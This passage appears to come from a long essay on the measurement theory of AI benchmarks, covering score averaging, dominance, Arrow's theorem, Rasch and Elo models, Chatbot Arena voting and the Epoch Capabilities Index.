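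The same report put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 75% on Tier 4 and noted that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% in early 2026. Rising from below 10% to 88% within months means solving many more problems, but it is much harder to tell how much mathematical ability grew. The 41 problems might be close together in difficulty for these models, in which case a moderate improvement would have been enough to solve most of them. Fable 5, at 88%, left only about five problems unsolved, and only those could separate it from a stronger model.

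If models have different strengths, combining the tiers can also hide which one is better at hard problems. Suppose model X solves 171 of the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and 8 of the 41 in Tier 4, while model Y solves 142 and 33. X has the higher total, 179 to 175, but Y solves 80% of Tier 4 and X only 20%. If we average each model's percentages for Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, Y leads by 65% to 40%. X has the higher total because the benchmark has about seven times as many problems in Tiers 1–3 as in Tier 4.

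Epoch AI has since added a harder set. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. Scores on a set of unsolved problems start at or near zero, so at first the set may do little to separate systems, even if their abilities differ widely.

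### When averages disagree about the order

So far, we could mostly trust the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. When we average over several benchmarks, the order is in doubt too. Suppose that model A scores 50% and 95% on two benchmarks, and model B scores 70% and 80%.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Mean score | Log-odds 1 | Log-odds 2 | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
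| Model A | 50% | 95% | 72.5% | 0 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Model B | 70% | 80% | 75% | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.12 |

B leads on the plain mean, and A leads on the mean of the log-odds. Switching scales doesn't change who leads on either benchmark, but it changes which lead is larger. In percentage points, B's lead of 20 on the first benchmark is larger than A's lead of 15 on the second. In odds, A's lead is larger, because its odds of success on the second benchmark are 4.75 times B's, while B's odds on the first are only 2.33 times A's.

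Even a leaderboard's overall ranking requires more than an ordinal measure of ability if it comes from an average. Averaging requires a known rate at which differences on one benchmark offset differences on another, and an ordinal measure provides no such rate.

### Dominance

We can avoid choosing a rate by ranking A above B only if A dominates B, meaning that A does at least as well on every benchmark and better on at least one. Dominance holds under every order-preserving transformation of the scores, even a different one for each benchmark. Neither model in the table dominates the other, so they remain unranked. A third model with 75% and 96% would dominate both.

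The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) applies the idea to optimizers, algorithms that search for the best value of a function. According to the paper, established benchmarking schemes are usually designed to produce one complete ranking, although the size of one optimizer's lead over another may not be comparable across test functions that differ in scale and difficulty.

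Dominance often cannot rank two models. If scores on ten benchmarks were unrelated, the chance that it could rank a given pair would be only 1 in 512. Real benchmarks overlap far more than that, but adding one can only break dominance or leave it unchanged. A model that leads by 20 points on nine benchmarks and trails by a tenth of a point on the tenth does not dominate, though most buyers would choose it.

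### Tasks as voters

Voting produces a complete ranking of models without comparing the sizes of their leads. Each task's ranking of the models counts as a vote, and a rule combines the votes. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example with nine tasks. It starts with three models, P, Q and R, and later adds a fourth, S.

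| Number of tasks | Order before S joins | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, majority voting on each pair of models yields no ranking. P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so the majorities form a circle even though each task ranks the models consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem for elections in 1785.

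Another rule counts how many one-on-one contests each model wins across all tasks. This always produces a ranking, though sometimes with ties. P and Q win 10 contests each, and R wins 7. After S is added, P has 16 wins, Q has 19 and R has 9. Q is now ahead of P, although the order of P, Q and R on each task is unchanged. S loses to Q on all nine tasks but beats P on three, so adding S gives Q nine more wins and P only six.

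In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids all such problems. Suppose there are at least two voters and three candidates, and a rule has to turn every possible combination of votes into one consistent ranking. Arrow's theorem states that the rule cannot satisfy all of these conditions:

- If every voter places X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order X and Y, and not on where they place other candidates.
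- No single voter decides the result whatever the others prefer.

Majority voting fails because it doesn't always give a consistent ranking, and counting wins violates the second condition.

These failures occur in real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares language models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and treats measures such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers. Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, which was faster and briefer than GPT-4. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. When models were ranked by their average rank across the measures, adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already present, dropped Claude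 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

Speed and brevity are not abilities in the usual sense, and they unsurprisingly conflict with accuracy. The high counts therefore don't show that circles are as common when every voter is a test of skill.

Arrow's theorem also applies only if the rule has to handle every possible combination of votes. Gordienko and colleagues looked for patterns in the votes that ensure majority voting gives a consistent ranking. In one of these, the models can be ordered so that performance on each measure peaks at one position and gets steadily worse in each direction away from it. If the models are ordered by size, for example, speed might peak at the small end, accuracy at the large end, and some other measure in between. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures, and the pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations. So a leaderboard's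 designers can check whether their own data allow a consistent ranking.

### Cardinal and ordinal benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt divide multi-task benchmarks into two classes. Cardinal benchmarks average the scores themselves, as BIG-bench does with accuracy. Ordinal benchmarks use only each task's ranking of the models, as HELM does when it compares models by how often one ranks above another. These names describe how a benchmark combines its results, and averaging scores does not make them a cardinal measure of ability.

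Arrow's theorem doesn't cover cardinal benchmarks, since they use the sizes of the gaps between scores as well as their order. But one weakness of cardinal benchmarks is that a task with widely spread scores influences the average more than a task with closely bunched scores. Zhang and Hardt tested this by imagining that random answers replace part of a task's answer key. The models' scores on that task then move closer together but keep their order. Suppose model A scores 50% on one task and 95% on a second, while model B scores 70% and 80%. If half of the first task's key becomes random, B's lead there shrinks from 20 points to 10. A's 15-point lead on the second task is now the larger one, so A overtakes B on average.

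Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of random answers that would change each cardinal benchmark's ranking most. For ordinal benchmarks, they ranked the top 20% of models and searched for the additional models that would change that ranking most. They also measured diversity, which is how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, the rankings of more diverse benchmarks were generally easier to change. The correlation between diversity and the share of model pairs that changed places was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones.

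SuperGLUE, whose language tasks resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13, and the search could reverse 12% of its model pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixed mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82. The search reversed 54% of its pairs and moved at least one of its 100 models by about 85 places.

These figures are close to a worst case. The search could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, which almost amounts to deleting the task, and deleting a task from a varied benchmark changes the result. With at least half of every answer key intact, the search still reversed 13% of the pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model by about 45 places. These results are more realistic, although they still come from a deliberate search for changes that disrupt the ranking.

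The trade-off between varied tasks and a stable ranking is unavoidable at the extremes. A benchmark made of one task copied many times has a perfectly stable ranking, but it measures performance on only one task. When tasks produce different rankings, a small change in the method of combining them can change the overall ranking.

### Noise in leaderboard rankings

Chance can also change the order. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro once set a Tier 4 record of 13% by solving one more of the 48 problems than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI noted that this difference was not statistically significant. Scores near 13% have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and one problem is worth about 2.

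Adding tasks reduces this kind of error only if each task supplies new information. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that some items remained linked after accounting for the abilities they shared. Two nearly identical questions count twice in the score but provide little more evidence than one. The models were not independent either, since many were modified copies or mixtures of a few base models.

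Hardy and colleagues also found that information about who submitted a model, including how well they had documented it, accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores relevant to ranking. This was more than the model's architecture or the way its developers had adapted it for use. They warn against reading this as a causal effect, because submitters also differ in training data and in other ways that nobody recorded.

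Trends based on raw scores were even less reliable. Hardy and colleagues estimated how quickly scores rise with model size, and this slope had a reliability of 0.53, where 1 would mean the same slope in every context. At 0.53, the slopes vary between contexts by almost as much as the average slope. The slope for a general ability fitted to the individual answers had a reliability of 0.97. That is a good reason to prefer fitted abilities for estimating trends, but a scale with unequal intervals could still produce a stable slope.

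### Ratings from judges

For tasks with no answer key, such as writing an essay, evaluators often have a language model judge the answers, either by choosing the better of two or by rating each on a scale such as 1 to 10. These ratings are ordinal unless there is evidence that each step on the scale reflects the same difference in quality.

Leaderboards nevertheless average these ratings. As with Mohs hardness numbers, relabeling the ratings without changing their order can change which average is higher. A model whose two answers receive 7 and 7 has a higher average than one whose answers receive 4 and 9, but a lower average if we relabel the 9 as 12. Rubrics, which award points for meeting listed criteria, raise the same problem when someone reads the total as a measure of quality, because a point for correct spelling adds as much to the total as a point for a sound argument.

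Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, warn that treating such ratings as interval data can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that collecting more ratings will not correct the error. They propose a statistical model that treats the ratings as ordered categories and estimates both the spacing between those categories and the severity of each judge.

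They tested this approach on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 had judged. Longer answers had an advantage regardless of quality, estimated at 0.163 in log-odds (95% interval 0.058 to 0.268). The estimated advantage for models from the judge's own developer was larger, at 0.411, which would multiply the odds of winning by about 1.5, but they gave no interval for it. They also reported a preference for the answer in second position, although its interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. Correcting for the biases changed the order of roughly one pair of models in ten.

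### When plain scores are enough

Percent-correct scores rank models well when the models come in the same order on every task. Every average of the scores then gives that order, whatever order-preserving scale we use for each task. Counting wins and majority voting also give that order.

How consistently benchmarks rank language models depends partly on how the models were prepared. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. When the models were tested as released, any two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order, on average. Agreement was somewhat higher between benchmarks in the same subject, but still only about 78% in mathematics. The researchers then trained every model on examples from each benchmark before testing it, so that no model had an advantage from having seen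 similar questions. Average agreement rose to about 88%, and it improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Unequal practice may therefore explain much of the disagreement among rankings. But Zhang and colleagues used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the largest systems. They also measured what models could do after extra training, and rankings of the models as released are still less consistent. Outsiders also can't easily verify that models were equally prepared. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, as Epoch AI discloses, has exclusive access to part of it.

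Consistent results across tasks support the order of the models but don't reduce the uncertainty about the size of the gaps between them. In the example with four levels of difficulty, the results on every task were consistent with the same order of models A, B and C, yet the two benchmarks showed opposite trends.

Another defence treats the score as an estimate of the share of tasks a model will complete, rather than as a measure of a hidden ability. Suppose a company receives 10,000 customer requests a month and tests a model on 200 of them, chosen at random. The model resolves 160. If next month's requests are similar, the company can expect the model to resolve about 80% of them, give or take 5.5 points. If an older model resolves 40%, the new one resolves twice as many. "Progress slowed" would mean that the latest model added fewer resolved requests than the one before. The unit is one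 request because the company cares about the requests themselves, and the mix of easy and hard ones is whatever customers send. If some requests matter more than others, the company can weight them by the money or time that resolving them saves.

This works because there is a definite collection of tasks to sample from. Federiakin points out that "mathematical reasoning" has no such collection, since it can be used in infinitely many situations, and no set of questions, however large, can be proven to represent them all. A percentage on a mathematics benchmark is therefore an exact measure of performance on that benchmark but an uncertain guide to mathematical ability. The open Erdős problems are an intermediate case. Each solution would be a result that mathematicians want, so the number solved is worth knowing even if it measures no general ability, but few mathematicians would consider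 all 68 equally valuable.

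## Units from odds in Elo ratings and the Rasch model

A benchmark score depends on which tasks the benchmark contains, much as a chess player's win rate depends on the opponents. Chess federations account for this by estimating both players' strength from the results of their games. Psychometricians use the same equation with a task in place of one player. Both methods measure differences in strength in a unit defined by the odds of winning.

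### Wins, losses and strength

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simple model of contests between two sides. Each player has a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of their games, which is odds of 3 to 1. The odds always equal the ratio of the two strengths. Multiplying every strength by ten changes no prediction, so the unit of strength is arbitrary. The zero point is fixed, because a player of strength zero would lose to everyone.

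The model makes testable predictions. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. With many players, statisticians look for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. They cannot find a finite strength for someone who has won every game, because a higher value would always fit the record better. Estimating the size of a gap therefore depends on upsets, the games that the weaker player wins.

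The physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations adopted. In its common modern form, a rating is a logarithm of strength, so gaps add instead of multiplying:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 120 means about 2 to 1. Adding 500 to every rating leaves these odds unchanged, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. In chess a draw counts as half a win, so the formula gives the expected score. Players gain or lose more points when the result is more surprising. If 20 points are at stake, a player rated 1,600 gains about 5 for beating one rated 1,400, but loses about 15 if beaten.

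### A task as the opponent

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published his model of test results in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In the Rasch model, a test-taker whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. If we write s for e^ability and t for e^difficulty, the chance is s / (s + t), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the task as the opponent and solving it as a win. One unit of Rasch ability corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

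Test-takers attempt tasks rather than play each other as chess players do. We can still compare two test-takers, because the difficulty of the task cancels out. The success rates below come from a table in Vessonen's *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*.

| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
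| Ability 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 23 | 23 |
| Odds multiplied by | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The gain in percentage points varies with the task, but the odds of success rise by the same factor on all three. Rasch called this property specific objectivity. Perline, Wright and Wainer explain in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that it lets us compare two people regardless of which tasks they attempted, and two tasks regardless of which people attempted them.

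Suppose that 100 test-takers each solve exactly one of two tasks, with 80 solving the first and 20 solving the second. The estimated gap in difficulty is ln(80 / 20) = 1.39, whether these test-takers are weak or strong, because a higher ability multiplies the odds on both tasks equally. For the same reason, two benchmarks with different mixtures of easy and hard tasks should give the same gap between two AI models, apart from chance, whereas a gap in percent-correct scores depends on the mixture. These results hold only if the data follow the Rasch model.

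### Equal steps and the choice of scale

Suppose models A, B and C have Rasch abilities of 0, 1 and 2, which look equally spaced. As Bradley–Terry strengths, the same abilities become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second step is almost three times the first. Michell rewrites the Rasch model this way, making success depend on the ratio of ability to difficulty instead of the difference between them. Both versions predict the same success rates, so no test result could show which is right.

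In both versions, each new model multiplied the odds of success by 2.7, so this claim about sizes doesn't depend on which version we use. The claim that ability grew by equal amounts is true only if we choose the additive form.

Researchers can also stretch part of an ability scale if they stretch the success curves with it. Lord (1975), in *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, examined six sets of test results and found that harder items tended to have steeper curves. He considered this pattern unpleasant and removed it by transforming the ability scale. Stretching the upper part of the scale spreads a steep curve over more units, which makes it flatter. So with the same test answers, harder items tended to separate people more sharply on the original scale but not on the transformed one.

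We can always choose a scale on which success at one particular item follows the Rasch curve. That choice fixes the scale, so we can only learn the curves of the other items by observation. If they have the same shape and slope, that is a fact about the items and the test-takers, not a result of how we chose the scale.

The results may still leave the shape of the curve uncertain. Elo's original system used a normal curve and assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game with a standard deviation of 200 points. The modern formula uses a logistic curve, as the Rasch model does.

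| Rating gap | Expected score, logistic | Expected score, normal | Odds, logistic | Odds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 3.2 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 92.1% | 10 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 100 to 1 | about 430 to 1 |

For players 200 points apart, these curves make predictions too similar to tell apart from game results. At 800 points, their predictions of the underdog's chances differ by a factor of four. Games between closely matched players therefore provide little evidence about how to compare a gap in a close contest with a gap in a lopsided one.

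### Tasks with unequal slopes

In the Rasch model every task has an equally steep curve. Real tasks often differ, so many researchers add a slope to each one:

log-odds of success = slope × (ability − difficulty)

The table compares task X (slope 0.5, difficulty 0) with task Y (slope 2, difficulty 0.5).

| Ability | Success on X | Success on Y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% |
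| 2 | 73% | 95% |

The curves cross at an ability of about 0.67. Y is harder than X for test-takers below that point and easier for those above it, so the two tasks no longer have the same order of difficulty for everyone. One unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by 1.6 on X and by 7.4 on Y. Specific objectivity is lost because the ratio of two test-takers' odds now depends on the task. Borsboom and Mellenbergh describe unequal slopes as a statistical interaction between ability and difficulty, which act separately when the curves are parallel.

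Researchers who fit this model to AI systems still obtain an interval scale. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that shifting or rescaling the abilities leaves every prediction unchanged if the item values change to match, so they have to fix the zero and the unit by convention. The intervals depend on giving every item a logistic curve. If each item could have a curve of its own shape, we could stretch any part of the scale without changing the predictions.

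The Dutch researcher Robert Mokken developed a model along these lines in 1971. It requires only that success on each item never falls as ability rises, and that the curves of different items don't cross. The model ranks people and ranks items, but it doesn't measure the gaps between them. X and Y would not fit even this model, because their curves cross. A looser version allows curves to cross and ranks only the people.

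Mokken's approach avoids claims that the data can't support, and a ranking is enough for many uses of tests, such as choosing the best candidate for a job. But judging whether progress in AI has sped up requires comparing distances between levels of ability, and Mokken's model gives only their order.

### What a fitting Rasch model is evidence for

Additive conjoint measurement derives intervals from how two factors, such as ability and difficulty, jointly order an outcome. Perline and colleagues presented the Rasch model as a version of it that allows for chance. They compared Rasch's method with a computer program that searched for whichever order-preserving transformation made the success rates most nearly additive. If the logistic curve were a poor choice, the two methods should have given different scales.

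The two sets of ability estimates gave almost the same scale, with a correlation of 0.997 for a questionnaire about convicts on parole and 0.990 for an intelligence test given to Danish recruits. However, the parole results fitted the additive model badly. They failed 24% of the double-cancellation tests, excluding those that the order of the rows and columns largely guaranteed they would pass. The close agreement shows that the logistic curve was about as good as any other for these data, but not that an additive scale was appropriate.

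The recruits' results were better, with 11% of the tests failing, but Perline and colleagues cited earlier experiments with failure rates between 0.2% and 2.6%. They also grouped people by total score, which they acknowledged is justified only if the Rasch model holds, so the check partly relied on the model being tested.

Ordinary statistical tests were also inconclusive. An overall measure of fit showed no problem with the parole results, except that they fit the model slightly too well. A more specific test, which checked whether each item was equally difficult for low and high scorers, rejected six of the nine items. A report that "the Rasch model fits" is therefore of little use unless it names the tests the model passed.

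Vessonen defends the use of such tests as evidence. Conjoint measurement theory proves that an interval scale exists if certain conditions hold, but not that they hold in a particular case. If the Rasch model is true, success rates satisfy the cancellation conditions, so results that fit the model are evidence that those conditions hold. On this view, the work of the mathematicians and the psychometricians is complementary. Vessonen adds that a good fit isn't enough to validate a test, because other evidence has to show that the test measures the intended attribute.

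The psychometrician Andrew Kyngdon objected that the Rasch model does not assign numbers to observed relations, because its equation concerns probabilities and a person's probability of solving an item is not observable. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) concedes that fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint measurement scale. It argues that it still could in principle, depending on what we accept as an observed relation, and that philosophers have not settled that question.

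Kyngdon's objection is weaker for AI systems, because testers can estimate a language model's success rate on a single item by giving it that item repeatedly. They can then check whether those rates have an additive order without first grouping different test-takers.

Michell raises a different difficulty, which *IRT Measurement Models for Conjoint Analysis* calls the "Rasch paradox". If testers removed every source of error, people would always solve the tasks within their ability and never solve the others, so every success rate would be 0% or 100%. The results would then show who was more able but not by how much, whereas in most sciences removing error makes a measurement more precise. Michell concludes that we need evidence for the intervals between abilities that doesn't depend on error.

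One reply is that the size of a gap is lost only when error disappears completely. If two gaps are 1 and 2 in log-odds and testers halve the error, the gaps become 2 and 4, so the second is still twice the first. Error might then be how we detect the intervals rather than what creates them. This means the intervals could exist, but it isn't the independent evidence that Michell asks for. The unit is also a problem, because a more consistent test makes every gap look larger even if nobody's ability has changed.

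This paradox arises in practice for AI because testers can set a language model to choose its most probable output at every step, which makes it give nearly the same answer each time. It then solves a given task on nearly every attempt or on almost none. Probabilities between 0 and 1 usually have to come from pooling tasks of similar estimated difficulty, some of which the model solves and some of which it fails. The unit therefore partly reflects how unevenly the model's skills are spread across those tasks.

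Borsboom and Mellenbergh defended psychometricians by appealing to the Quine–Duhem thesis. In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, Michell replies that they misread the philosopher Pierre Duhem, because what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. He adds that he accused psychometricians, not their models, of pathological science.

The psychometrician Susan Embretson takes a more modest position, which Michell also discusses. She accepts that psychological traits have "no natural metric", and defends the Rasch scale because its intervals have a uniform meaning for the chance of solving items. Michell answers that usefulness is not evidence that the trait is a quantity. He is right, but many questions about AI don't require the trait to be one. People can use a well-fitting Rasch scale to find out whether the odds of solving a certain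 kind of task have grown faster than before, though not whether ability, in some further sense, has grown faster too.

### Opponents, cycles and draws

An Elo rating describes a player's position relative to a pool of opponents. If everyone in the pool improved equally, the odds between them and the gaps in their ratings would stay the same. Two pools that never play each other can each have a player rated 1,500, even if one is much stronger. Fixed reference tasks make a general improvement visible because stronger models solve them more often.

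The pool matters even more when results run in a circle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. No single number per player can represent these results. If each pair plays equally often, the best-fitting strengths are equal, which wrongly implies that each player has a 50% chance of winning every game. Now suppose the pool contains nine players who all play exactly like B, and every pair still meets equally often. Because A does well against these nine and C does badly, the best-fitting strengths now predict that A beats C 77% of the time, although A wins 30% of those games.

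Frequent draws make the Elo gaps between near-perfect players small. The best chess engines make so few mistakes that games between them from the normal starting position usually end in a draw. Suppose engine A wins 2 of 100 such games and draws the rest. Its score is 51%, which corresponds to a lead of 7 Elo points. To separate strong engines, tournament organisers often start games from positions that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. If A won 30 of 100 such games, drew 60 and lost 10, its score would be 60% and its lead would be 70 points, ten times as large as before, even though only the starting positions had changed.

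The best engines essentially never lose to humans, so those games alone put no upper limit on the rating gap. That doesn't make an engine infinitely better at chess. People lose these games because they make mistakes that the engine can exploit. Avoiding mistakes is a large part of playing well, but a chess player who calls an engine "better" might also mean that its ideas are deeper, and a win rate combines the two.

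The format of the contest also affects the unit. If A has 2 to 1 odds of beating B in a single game, A leads by about 120 Elo points. In a best-of-three match, A's odds rise to 20 to 7, which is a lead of about 182 points. Longer matches reduce the effect of luck. Some games also involve less luck than others, so a 100-point lead in backgammon need not represent the same difference in skill as a 100-point lead in chess.

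Winning is the point of a competitive game, but people don't study mathematics in order to answer test questions. A test-taker whose odds of solving a set of problems rise from 1-to-1 to 10-to-1 has definitely become better at solving them. That doesn't mean they know ten times as much mathematics or could prove a theorem in a tenth of the time.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, applies these methods to language models on a large scale. A user enters a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site's operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publish the results on an Elo-style scale. With a 100-point lead, users are expected to prefer the leading model about 64% of the time, and with a 10-point lead, about 51%.

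A gap on this scale measures how people voted, and it would change if they made different requests. If most users asked for things that both models do well, their votes would split almost evenly and the ratings would be close. Harder requests could spread the same models further apart. The voters' tastes also affect the ratings. In the study by Katoch and colleagues, GPT-4 as a judge favored longer answers by the equivalent of about 28 Elo points, which is more than enough to reorder models with similar ratings. Human voters may have different biases, but their votes also reflect both style and substance.

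The order at the top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of about 57,000 votes (0.003%) changed which model came first. This was a search for the worst case, and it mainly shows that the leading models were almost tied. Readers can see that from the gap between the models' ratings, but not from their ranks alone.

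Developers can also influence which results appear. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many variants raises the published rating even if all are equally good. With a standard error of 10 points for each variant, the highest of 27 equal models would be rated about 20 points too high on average. The Bradley–Terry formula does not correct for this, because it assumes that every model's results are a fair sample.

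Ability estimates from a fixed set of questions don't depend on what users happen to ask, but they still depend on how testers ask the questions. Takayama and Shimizu combined results on the knowledge test MMLU from two public sources. The Open LLM Leaderboard gave the probability each model assigned to the correct option, while HELM gave only whether the answer was right. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. Takayama and Shimizu therefore define ability as performance on a particular benchmark under a particular procedure, and caution against treating it as general intelligence or reasoning skill.

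## Joining many benchmarks into one index

Because of floor and ceiling effects, a single benchmark covers only part of the range between weak and strong AI models. To follow progress over several years, researchers have to join results from tests of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded, introduced the method.

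### How shared models connect the benchmarks

The method takes the item response formula with a separate slope for each item, and treats a whole benchmark as one item:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic curve of the Rasch model, so a score of 50% again means capability equals difficulty. If a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, its slope is steep, because a small increase in capability takes a model from solving a few of them to solving most of them.

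Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmark, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy one, and a new model scores 50% on the hard one. A third model takes both and scores 88% and 12%. These scores are log-odds of +2 and −2, so the third model is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's, which puts the new model 4 units above the old one. If the third model had scored 90% and 10%, the gap would have been 4.4 units, so small errors in the connecting scores matter when those scores are near 0% or 100%.

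Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would contain 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of it was empty. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect the rest. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or the computing power used to train each model, so the formula does not assume that capability rises over time.

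The current index uses the same formula with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also sets a stricter condition for including a model, requiring at least four of its scores to lie between 10% and 90%. This makes the connections depend less on the ends of the curve.

### The zero, the unit and recent values

As in other item response models with slopes, we can shift or rescale the capabilities without changing any prediction, as long as we adjust the difficulties and slopes to match. Someone therefore has to choose the zero and the unit.

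Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. GPT-5's score is 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the first scale and 15% higher on the second. Because the percentage depends on the choice of scale, it does not measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

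The values below come from Epoch AI's table of the index in the summer of 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
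| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in that table, but the last three models scored within a point of one another and their intervals overlap almost completely, so their order is uncertain. All three scored clearly above GPT-5.

New anchors change the index's zero and unit, but they should not change the ratio between two gaps. In the paper, the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 was 4 times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while in the table it is 5.2 times. New data and a new fitting method can explain the difference, especially since GPT-4's position is uncertain by several points in either direction.

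### What a ten-point gain means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

In the formula, a gain of a given size multiplies a model's odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale the model starts. Epoch AI illustrates slopes with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21.

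However, nobody could use ARC-AGI to observe both gains in the FAQ's example. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72%. Going from 100 to 110 raises it from 0.007% to 0.06%, which would take thousands of puzzles to detect. Researchers can see the gain from 100 to 110 only on easier benchmarks. To say that the two gains are equal, they have to trust the shape of the curve and every connection between the easy benchmarks and the hard ones.

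People's impressions don't provide an independent check either. When Ho and colleagues added older models to their data, the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that several notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the change feel gradual, and that their estimates for the oldest models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but if impressions can be wrong in this way, "equally impressive" is a poor definition of equal intervals, and it is less precise than the statement about odds.

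### The shape of the curve

The spacing of the index depends on the link function, the curve that converts a gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that runs from 0% to 100% and is flat beyond those points. The two predicted held-out scores about equally well, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%.

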